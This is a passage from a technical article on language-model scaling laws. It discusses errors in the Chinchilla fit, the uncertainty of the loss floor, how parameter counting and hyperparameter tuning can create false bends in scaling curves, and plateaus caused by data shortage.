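| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
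| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

They found two separate mistakes. One was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 percent at 10^11 tokens and makes the printed formula's loss predictions consistently off.

The other mistake was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up. Their fitting program adjusts the constants step by step until the error stops shrinking. Averaging made each improvement smaller, so the program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the lead researchers on the original study confirmed this.

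Early stopping also explains the narrow confidence intervals that the replication disputed. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. An interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and they had a few hundred. Their fitted formula also implied that Chinchilla should have had about 70 tokens per parameter, but they used 20, which their other two methods supported. The refitted formula also gives about 20, so it mostly agrees with the other two methods.

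One can see how the correction changes a loss forecast by choosing the N and D that minimise the loss each formula predicts for a given compute budget, C = 6ND.

| Compute (FLOP) | Original fit, as printed | Original fit, before rounding | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.60 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 10^21 | 2.33 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.91 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 10^26 | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
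| 10^28 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.84 |

The printed formula and the refit both give 2.14 nats at 10^22 FLOP, about three times the largest of the nine fixed budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues used in one set of experiments. The exact match is partly luck, because rounding error raises the printed curve and makes it cross the refitted one there. The unrounded fit, which is a fairer comparison, agrees with the refit to within about 0.01 nats at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, where there were many runs. The gap then grows steadily, reaching 0.10 nats at 10^28 FLOP.

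A gap of 0.10 nats is large at that scale, because the curves are nearly flat. Reaching a loss of 1.90 takes about 10^24 FLOP under the unrounded fit and about 2 × 10^25 under the refit. Reaching 1.80 takes about 7 × 10^25 FLOP under the unrounded fit and is impossible under the refit, whose floor is above 1.80.

The curves can agree at small scale and separate later because a fast approach to a high floor looks much like a slow approach to a low one, as long as the measurements stop well short of either floor. The refit has a higher floor than the original, and its excess loss falls faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.178 instead of 0.155.

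### How many other curves fit as well?

The refit's standard error on E is only 0.03, but it comes from refitting the same formula to random resamples of the same 240 runs, so it doesn't reflect doubts about the formula or about how the original group trained its models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also arrived at E = 1.8172, but it used the same recovered runs, so the match confirms the calculation without adding new evidence about the value of E for text.

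That study also tested how well the Chinchilla formula describes these runs. Two flexible methods that assume no formula, a neural network and kernel regression, had about half the formula's average squared error on runs held out at random. When the study fitted a separate curve to each model size, the exponent for data varied from about 0.3 to 0.6, although the formula assumes it is constant. Such flexible methods may describe the measured range better, but they give no reason to trust any particular limit outside it.

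Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much equally good fits can differ when extrapolated. They took four collections of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla runs, and fitted the five-constant formula in the usual way. They searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the resulting curves at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves, depending on the collection.

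Some of this spread comes from poor fitting. The usual procedure left the fitting error 2 to 180 percent above the best achievable value, and many mediocre fits have errors that large. But better fitting does not always remove the spread. In an artificial example with three constants, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

Advice about how to divide compute is more stable, as expected, since it doesn't depend on E. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found that its recommendations held up. An analysis can therefore be a reliable guide to model size even if it provides little information about the eventual loss.

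### What the fitted floor depends on

Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, but its fitted value depends on the text, tokenizer, context length and formula used.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 small models on each of six data sets, ranging from web pages to computer code, and found that each data set needed its own floor. The floor also depends on how closely the training text matches the test text. Loss on code levels off much higher for a model trained on ordinary English than for one trained on code, and training on more English will not close that gap.

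The floor per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the data. Henighan and colleagues found a similar effect of encoding in images, where the floor fell from 3.12 to 2.20 nats per token as they stored the same photographs at higher resolution. For text, measuring loss in bits per byte avoids some of this dependence. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, 7 percent below the best loss it measured, 0.638 for Kimi-K2-Base. At 4.3 characters per token, as in Kaplan's training text, and one byte per character, 0.593 would be about 1.77 nats per token. That lies between the two Chinchilla floors, but it doesn't show which is more accurate, because the text was different and the models saw only 512 bytes of context.

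A model with a short context window has a higher loss floor than one with a long window, because earlier text helps to predict what follows. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English passages and concluded that the entropy per character stopped falling after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the measurement over longer stretches using language models, and in many of the texts the estimate was still falling at around 10,000 characters. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, two-layer transformers that saw 100 tokens at a time had a fitted floor of 2.80 nats, and the estimate for small models that saw 50 was about 3.2 nats. Other settings differed too, so context may not account for the whole gap.

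The choice of formula can remove the floor altogether. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.219 nats. A more flexible formula called Farseer, in which the effect of data depends on model size, gave a floor of zero. Luo and colleagues then trained three larger runs to compare the two forecasts:

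| Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Error of Chinchilla formula | Error of Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.257 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 150 | 0.254 | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 424 | 0.259 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Farseer was more accurate each time, which shows that the Chinchilla formula flattened too early on this data. Luo and colleagues suggested that scaling may have no theoretical ceiling. But if the floor were zero, a good enough model could predict every variable name and comment in a program it had never seen. Farseer's accuracy doesn't show that the entropy of code is zero, because a formula can correctly predict the loss at the next scale and still be wrong about the limit.

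### How seriously to take the floor

Empirical evidence, as well as the theoretical argument, supports including a floor. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* notes that leaving it out biased the exponents of early fits. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refitted six Pythia models with and without a floor. Without one, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two and the squared error of the fit rose almost tenfold. Adding a floor also reduced the error of forecasts for larger Pythia models in the earlier comparison of formulas. When models get close to the limit, as with the 8 × 8 images, the loss flattens out.

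Objections to the floor concern its value, and sometimes whether it is meaningful at all. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* argues that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generating process from which to calculate it. A fixed collection of documents, sampled in a fixed way, is arguably definite enough to have an entropy, but that gives a floor only for one data set and one context length, not a single floor for language. A practical objection is that no lab has unlimited text. In the formula that *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes, every finite data set has its own effective floor above E, and only more data lowers it.

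Some researchers now openly treat E as an assumption. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares two designs for models that handle both text and images. It fits one shared floor to both designs, 0.607 for text, and calls this a structural assumption. It does not claim that the measurements identify the limit. It then repeats the fits with lower floors. Every exponent falls, but even at 5 percent of the fitted floor, the exponent for mixed text and images in one of the designs is still about twice the one for text. The finding that the mixed exponent is larger in that design therefore does not depend on knowing E.

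The forecast that loss has almost stopped falling depends on which fit is used. At 10^26 FLOP, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss 0.06 nats above its floor, while the original formula with unrounded coefficients predicts a loss 0.10 nats above a lower floor. Training one more model with the same recipe at 10^24 FLOP could help to choose between them, because their predictions there differ by 0.06 nats, or about 3 percent. But even the refit predicts that this model's loss would be 0.14 nats above the floor, so curves with other floors could fit the enlarged set of runs just as well.

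## Which bends come from how models are counted, tuned and trained?

A scaling curve plots measured losses against counted sizes, and either can be wrong. Even if the best achievable loss follows a perfect power law in model size, the measured curve bends if poor training adds more to the loss at some sizes than at others. It also bends if the count of parameters or compute misses a larger share at some sizes than at others. A count that is off by the same factor at every size only shifts the line sideways on log-log axes.

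In this invented example, four models follow Kaplan's line, with losses of 3.37 nats at 10 million parameters, 2.83 at 100 million, 2.38 at 1 billion and 1.99 at 10 billion. In one case, poor settings add 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 nats to the losses of the three smallest models, from smallest to largest. In the other, they add 0.05 nats to the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.25 to that of the 10-billion-parameter model.

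| Size range | Local slope, all models well tuned | Small models badly tuned | Large models badly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M to 100M | 0.076 | 0.098 | 0.076 |
| 100M to 1B | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.067 |
| 1B to 10B | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.034 |

The slope falls with size in both cases. When the small models are the badly tuned ones, a line through the two smallest predicts a loss of 1.87 at 10 billion parameters. The actual loss is 1.99, so the 10-billion-parameter model seems to have hit a plateau even though nothing is wrong with it.

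### The parameters that Kaplan left out

A transformer's embeddings represent each input token as a list of numbers, and its output layer, called the head, turns the model's final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The size of both depends on the size of the vocabulary and the width of the network, and it grows much more slowly than the rest of the model. The embeddings and head therefore make up most of a very small model and almost none of a very large one.

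Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their counts because, with them included, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on total size. Without them, models of different depths followed a single trend, except those with fewer than two layers. The graph of loss against compute also has what they call a "conspicuous lump" at about 9 × 10^14 FLOP, where the best model for the budget changes from one layer to two. They excluded the one-layer models from their fits.

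Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what this way of counting does to the results. If depth grows in proportion to width, the main body of the network grows as the cube of the width, while the embeddings grow only in proportion to it. The embeddings should therefore grow as the cube root of the rest. Using the model shapes that Hoffmann and colleagues had listed, they fitted

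N_total = N + ωN^(1/3), with ω = 47,491

where N now excludes the embeddings. They put this into the Chinchilla formula, which had used the total count:

L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B/(C/6N)^β

C is compute as Kaplan and colleagues counted it, excluding embeddings. The data term keeps its form because C/6N is still the number of training tokens. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best model size for each compute budget.

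With total parameters, the answer is a power law in compute with exponent β/(α + β), or 0.51 with the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without the embeddings it is no longer a power law at all. The exponent depends on where one measures it, as the following values from their formula show:

| Parameters without embeddings | Embedding parameters | Embedding share of total | Local exponent of best model size against compute |
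|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.2 million | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 5% | 0.54 |

When embeddings are left out of the parameter count, the counted size of small models grows much faster than their true size. Doubling the count from 1 million to 2 million raises the true total by only about 39 percent. To imitate the study by Kaplan and colleagues, Pearce and Song simulated 20 models from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion and fitted one power law to the most compute-efficient of them. The exponent was 0.78 with the corrected Chinchilla constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to the 0.73 in Kaplan's study. Pearce and Song also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with every parameter counted and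 0.74 without the embeddings.

The same simulation explains why Kaplan's loss curve looked straight. A power law without a floor, fitted to the simulated losses, had an exponent of 0.066 or 0.069, depending on the constants. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.057 before adjusting for batch size and 0.050 after. Leaving out the embeddings stretches the small-model end of the horizontal axis, which makes the curve shallower there. This offsets much of the flattening that the floor causes at the large-model end, so a counting error can hide a real bend as well as create a false one.

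### Closing the gap step by step

The simulation shows that counting could explain the disagreement between the two laws, but other differences between the studies might matter too. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They started from Kaplan's main choices and corrected them one at a time.

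| Setup | Exponent of best model size, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune settings for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

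The right comparison for the copy is the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found before their batch-size adjustment lowered it to 0.73. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted figure, getting 0.717 when they kept their tuned settings but went back to the old counting and warmup.

Counting the last layer, or head, made the largest difference. Looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, but the head calculates a score for each of about 50,000 tokens. The smallest model had 5.2 million parameters with the head and 0.33 million without it. Kaplan's method, which leaves out the head, would therefore understate the smallest model's compute by a factor of 16, but the largest model's by only 8 percent.

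Warmup is the opening stretch of training, during which the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Many small models should have finished training before then, but they needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, so they seemed to need more data than they did. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters. With this change, the best run length was always at least five times the warmup.

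Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different part of the schedule, the gradual decay of the learning rate after warmup. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, calls this the most widely circulated explanation for the disagreement, but the experiments are evidence against it. Kaplan's decay was so slow that the learning rate barely fell during runs at these budgets, yet matching the decay to each run's length moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final setup reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate.

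The last correction concerned hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. With Kaplan's batch size of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models would train for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues tuned batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting on models of up to 108 million parameters, then extended the trends to larger models. Batch size grew from 20 sequences for the smallest model to 640 for the largest, and the learning rate fell from 0.013 to 0.0024.

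Shorter warmup and better settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token at small compute budgets, but hardly changed it at the largest. The uncorrected small models therefore had losses well above the best they could achieve, as in the invented case where a good large model looks like a plateau. Learning-rate decay instead helped more as compute grew, so a curve measured at a constant learning rate would fall too slowly at the large end.

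Kaplan's errors also partly cancelled. Long warmup and large batches raised the losses of small models, while leaving the head out of the compute count understated their compute. On a graph of loss against compute, runs that copy Kaplan's setup and fully corrected runs follow nearly the same curve, although they imply very different model sizes. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the underlying experiments are sound.

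Only the tuned runs followed a power law with a floor that extrapolated well. Porian and colleagues tested the extrapolation by training a 901-million-parameter model with about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly three times the largest budget in their main experiments. Its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. These budgets are still far below those of Hoffmann and colleagues, and all three corrections matter less as models grow. These corrections explain bends among small models, and forecasts that start from them, much better than they could explain a flat stretch at 100 billion parameters.

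### How much tuning a small model needs

Lourie and colleagues directly measured how tuning affects a fitted law. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them at 67 and 134 million, and kept 268 million for the final test. At each size they drew combinations of hyperparameters at random and fitted the law to the best ones. The test losses always came from the best combinations in their entire search.

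| Configurations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law reliably |
| 64 | Clear law, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate law |

When each model size is tuned with only a few random tries, how close it gets to its best loss depends on luck. Of the random configurations, 7.9 percent came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one such configuration about 28 percent of the time at the smaller size and 73 percent at the larger. The smaller size would need 16 tries to reach 73 percent.

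Even that threshold is loose. At 4.3 characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token, which is more than half the drop in loss on Kaplan's line between 10 million and 100 million parameters. A search that gets this close at one size and much closer at the next can easily produce a false bend.

Larger models are easier to tune partly because fewer settings matter independently. Lourie and colleagues estimate an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which is the number of independent ways that changing the settings affects the loss near its best value. In their theory, the expected shortfall after M random tries shrinks as M^(−2/γ), so quadrupling the number of tries halves the shortfall when γ is 4 and cuts it by a factor of 16 when γ is 1. Their estimates of γ fell towards 1 as models grew, but changed much less with more training data.

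Other choices made the law's predictions more accurate, but the law was visible without them. Choosing the best configuration separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error on the test models, and learning-rate decay cut it by 98 percent. This is consistent with the earlier result that decay barely affects the best split between model size and data, because an analyst can find the right split without decay and still forecast the loss badly.

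The two groups' findings on how to count parameters are probably compatible, although they seem to disagree. Lourie and colleagues judged how well a law predicts loss. They tried six ways of counting, with and without embeddings, the head and the compute used by attention (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another). All six gave reasonable laws, and they conclude that counting makes little difference. Porian and colleagues measured how the best model size grows with compute, and counting the head was their largest single correction. When a formula has several free constants, they can be refitted to a different way of counting and still predict loss well. The exponent for model size has to change, because it describes how the count itself grows.

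Some of the scatter around a scaling curve may come from differences in training settings. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) trained a language model to predict a run's final loss from its full configuration. They trained it on 3,225 public runs of models with up to 430 million parameters and tested it on runs of larger models. Its average error was 20 to 40 percent lower than the Chinchilla formula's. Some improvement was to be expected, because the Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss for every run with the same N and D, however badly tuned. The predictor could help show whether a disappointing run had poor settings, but Zhang, Wen and Ma doubt that it would work for a new architecture or data set.

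### One learning rate for every size

Poor tuning of small models makes the early part of a curve too steep, but a fixed learning rate can also raise the losses at the large end. In the tuned settings of Porian and colleagues, the best learning rate fell with parameter count N roughly as N^−0.33. An engineer who used 0.003 at every size would be at less than a quarter of the best rate at 5 million parameters and slightly above it at 901 million. If the trend continued to 100 billion parameters, the best rate would be about 0.0005, and 0.003 would be six times too high. Weight updates would then overshoot, so training would settle at a higher loss or become unstable. Because the mismatch grows with size, the curve would flatten.

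Larger models tolerate a mismatched learning rate better, which counteracts this effect, so a small mismatch may do little harm. But Pearce and Song's experiments with tiny models show that a mismatch can still distort a scaling study. The exponent for the best model size was 0.58 when all five sizes shared one learning rate and 0.49 when each size used its own best rate.

Instead of using a fixed learning rate, many labs find the best rate at several small model sizes and extend a straight line through those points on log-log axes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* that this line is only locally accurate. They trained models of 22 to 707 million parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens, with learning rates spaced by factors of two. At the larger sizes and longer runs, the trend in the best rate curved upward, so a straight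 line through the smaller runs predicted too low a rate.

One explanation for the curve involves the effective learning rate, which is how much each step changes the direction of the model's weights. Normalization layers cancel most of the effect of the weights' overall size, so mainly their direction matters. With a low learning rate, the overall size takes a long time to settle, and a somewhat higher rate shortens that phase. The best effective learning rate stayed much closer to a straight line.

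The following results are for the largest model trained on 100 billion tokens. The budget is the compute spent on the smaller runs, as a share of one full run.

| How they predicted the learning rate | Budget | Loss above the best | Extra compute to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From shorter runs, ordinary rate | 13% | 0.0066 | 17% |
| From shorter runs, effective rate | 13% | 0.0005 | 1.2% |
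| From smaller models, ordinary rate | 21% | 0.0030 | 7.9% |
| From smaller models, effective rate | 21% | 0.0011 | 2.2% |

The predicted learning rate was only about half the best one, but the resulting loss gap of 0.0066 is too small to look like a plateau. Recovering that gap still takes 17 percent more compute, because the curve is already so shallow. These experiments show that a lab can follow a careful tuning rule and still get further from the best achievable loss as it scales up, but they don't show that a mispredicted learning rate has caused a visible plateau in any large model.

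### When the recipe itself bends the curve

A curve can also bend when the recipe is constant and the tuning is adequate. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained thousands of transformers on simulated unreliable hardware, which might use less energy than ordinary chips. During training and testing, they set random blocks of four numbers to zero inside the network's matrix multiplications, each block with probability p. The losses of these models required an extra term in the scaling law:

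L = E + exp(a₀ − a₁n − a₂n²) + exp(b₀ − b₁d)

Here n and d are the logarithms of N and D, each measured relative to 40 million. If a₂ is zero, the model-size term is an ordinary power law with exponent a₁. Otherwise its local slope is a₁ + 2a₂n, which changes steadily with size. For models trained without faults, a₂ was set to zero. For the others, the fitted a₂ was positive and grew with the fault rate before levelling off, while a₁ shrank.

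A positive a₂ means the curve starts shallow and steepens, so a straight line fitted to small models would overestimate the loss of large ones. McCourt and colleagues express the same result as the ratio of an ordinary model's size to that of a fault-trained model with the same loss. This ratio fell at first as models grew, then rose beyond a critical size. Someone who tested only the smaller models would have concluded that faults do more harm as models grow.

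The largest models had about a billion parameters, too small to determine the loss floor, E, so the paper fixed it at about 1.5. If that value is too high, it would create false curvature in this same direction, because subtracting too much makes the remaining loss seem to fall faster and faster. The paper reports that the choice made no qualitative difference and that the trend is visible without the fit. The result concerns an unusual recipe and gives no reason to expect the same bend in ordinary training, but it is a case where a constant recipe does not produce a single power law.

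Faults that appear only after training have a different effect. When McCourt and colleagues trained models without faults and then tested them at a high enough fault rate, more training data could make the loss worse. A bend in such a curve would come from the test conditions and would not appear if the same models were tested on reliable hardware.

### How to expose a false bend

It makes sense to start by replotting the losses against total parameters and against compute that includes the head, since this requires no new training. If the bend moves or disappears, the count was at least part of the cause. This check matters most below about 100 million parameters. At a billion parameters, embeddings are only about 5 percent of the total in the Chinchilla model shapes, so they can't explain a flat stretch among much larger models. The analyst should plot one-layer models separately, since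 they lie off the trend under either count.

Learning-rate schedules are easy to check. Warmup should be a small part of even the shortest run, and the learning rate should finish decaying when the run ends. A loss read partway through a long run is usually higher than the final loss of a run that finishes its decay at that point, so mixing the two can bend a curve. If the models on the flat part of the curve had unsuitable schedules, the analyst has to retrain them.

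Retuning takes more compute than any other check. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows as the square of model size, and Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. A thorough search is therefore practical for small models, but for large ones it may only be practical to try a few learning rates on either side of the one used. If one of them brings the loss back to the trend, the plateau came from poor tuning, but if none does, another setting could still be the cause.

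Using a scaling law to judge whether models are well tuned can be circular. Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable loss trend is a sign of good hyperparameters, and Lourie and colleagues treat a missing scaling law as a likely sign of bad ones or of a fault in the model or code. An analyst who retunes only the models that lie above the line, and stops when they reach it, would never find a real plateau. Retuning the neighbouring sizes with the same effort guards against this, because if their losses also fall, the bend may remain.

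## When is a plateau in model size really a shortage of data?

Even when models are well tuned and their parameters are counted correctly, they can stop improving with size if they all train on the same amount of text. In the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, increasing the model size N shrinks only A/N^α. If the amount of data D is fixed, B/D^β stays the same, so the loss levels off at E + B/D^β instead of at E.

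### A worked example with 20 billion tokens

The refitted Chinchilla constants give these losses when every token is new:

| Training tokens | 1B parameters | 10B parameters | 100B parameters | Unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.33 | 2.24 | 2.17 |
| 200 billion | 2.33 | 2.13 | 2.04 | 1.97 |
| 2 trillion | 2.24 | 2.04 | 1.96 | 1.88 |
| Unlimited | 2.17 | 1.98 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

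Increasing a model from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters lowers the loss by only 0.09 nats if the training data stays at 20 billion tokens, but by 0.29 nats if the data also grows tenfold. The 100-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens has an excess loss of 0.43 nats, of which 0.36 comes from the data term and 0.07 from the model-size term. Ten times as much data would lower its loss about five times as much as ten times as many parameters.

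An analyst who has only the top row can't tell that data is the problem. Those losses fit L = 2.17 + A/N^α perfectly, so fitting a curve with a floor would give 2.17 as the irreducible loss, when the true floor is 1.82. More model sizes, more random seeds and better tuning would all lead to the same wrong value, because every run has the same data penalty. The 2.17 here is an example of the effective floor that *Practical Scaling Laws* assigns to every finite data set.

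### The matching plateau when data grows

The left-hand column shows a shortage of parameters instead. With 1 billion parameters, the loss falls from 2.53 to 2.33 with ten times more text and to 2.24 with a hundred times more, but no amount of text can bring it below 2.17.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) derives both plateaus in a mathematical model that can be solved exactly. The artificial data varies along many hidden directions. A few account for much of the variation, and the rest account for less and less, following a power law. The learner turns each example into N random features and fits a linear regression to T examples. Roughly, each additional example lets it learn about one more direction, which takes one more parameter to represent.

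If model size N grows while dataset size T is fixed, the model runs out of examples from which to learn new directions, and the loss settles at a value that depends only on T. The loss likewise settles at a value that depends only on N if T grows while N is fixed. Collecting more data makes the loss at the first plateau fall as a power law again, and increasing N and T together avoids both plateaus.

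Neither remedy removes the limit set by the model's finite number of hidden directions. Once N or T exceeds that number, the usual scaling law breaks down. Maloney and colleagues noted that no language-model experiment had yet shown this breakdown, and they did not know how many such directions natural text has. Unlike a neural network, their learner can't develop its own features, so the model explains how a bottleneck can arise but doesn't predict where one will occur in a transformer.

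### What repeated text is worth

A lab that is short of data and has no more text to add can train for several epochs, or passes through the same text. The Chinchilla formula doesn't cover this case because it treats every token as new.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, to measure how fast repeated text loses its value. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

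D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) derives the formula from a sum in which each epoch is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, which is 15/16 when R* = 15. Four epochs are worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth about 10.5, and endless repetition is worth no more than 16.

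In their measurements, too, a few repeats did little harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. In the worked example, unlimited repetition would make 20 billion tokens equivalent to at most 320 billion unique ones. This would lower the plateau from 2.17 to about 1.95, which is still well above E.

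Muennighoff and colleagues applied the same kind of formula to model size. Under their law, parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text also lose value, which produces a second plateau, this time in N. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, traced this plateau to a fitting choice. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken their basic Chinchilla constants from the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, and these explained only 71 percent of the variance in Muennighoff's own single-epoch losses. Constants refitted to those losses explained 99 percent. With the refitted constants, the fitted limit on useful parameters rose from about 6 times the compute-optimal size to more than 3,000 times, which in practice removes the plateau.

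The original law also did not account for the loss going up again in the experiments when there were too many epochs or parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues did not model this because they expected suitable regularization, meaning training methods that discourage memorization, to prevent it.

### A plateau removed by changing the recipe

Later experiments support that expectation. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. For the standard recipe, they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs separately at each size but left weight decay at the usual 0.1. Weight decay pulls a model's weights towards zero at every step, one way to discourage memorization.

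Under this recipe, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The best loss was 3.75. The models were overfitting, meaning they kept getting better at predicting the training text while getting worse on held-out text.

Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay together with the other two settings:

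| Parameters | Best epochs, standard recipe | Best epochs, tuned weight decay | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings the loss fell at every increase in size and closely followed

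L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. So the plateau in the first set of runs came from the recipe, even though the text really was scarce.

The corrected curve still flattens quickly because its excess loss shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N. According to the fitted law, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was within 0.05 nats of the asymptote of 3.43. Stronger weight decay removed the overfitting and left a plateau at a lower loss.

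Four model sizes are few for estimating three constants, but this floor is better determined than most because the largest models had nearly reached it. Repeating the experiment with three random seeds changed the estimate by at most 0.02 nats.

Even the 3.43 limit applies to only one recipe. Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text and averaged their outputs, a method called ensembling. With three models, the loss was below 3.43. The researchers estimated that it would approach 3.34 as the number of models grew without limit, and 3.17 if the size of each model also grew without limit. The 3.17 estimate is less certain because it comes from fitting one curve to the estimated limits of several others. They calculated that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to reach 3.17.

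More text lowers all of these asymptotes. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted power laws to the results. Depending on the recipe, the laws approached final floors between 1.89 and 1.96 nats, far below 3.43. If these extrapolations are even roughly right, most of the loss that remained above the final floor at 200 million tokens came from the shortage of text.

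Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect of regularization in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. A 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million unique tokens had a loss of 3.88 with the usual weight decay and 3.42 after they tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together.

### When a larger model makes the loss worse

A law that represents overfitting needs a term that grows with model size. In their simplest version, Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

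L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P R N/U

Here U is again the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra epochs. Repeated tokens still reduce the data term as if they were new, but the penalty rises with each repeat and is greater for larger models and smaller data sets. If U and R are fixed, the loss no longer levels off as N grows. It reaches a minimum and then rises. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best size:

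N^(1+α) = αAU/(PR)

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the law to models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 percent, from 0.023 to 0.007. For 200 million unique tokens and eight epochs, the best model size from the equation is about 250 million parameters with the weaker weight decay and 670 million with the stronger one. A version of the law with four penalty constants, which fits better, gives about 260 million and 580 million. A researcher who tested models of a few hundred million parameters could therefore find a plateau with the weaker weight decay and steady progress with the stronger one.

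They tested this by training the configurations their law recommended for 250 million unique tokens. The losses below are the natural logarithms of the perplexities they reported.

| Compute (FLOP) | Model and epochs, weight decay 0.1 | Loss | Model and epochs, weight decay 1.0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
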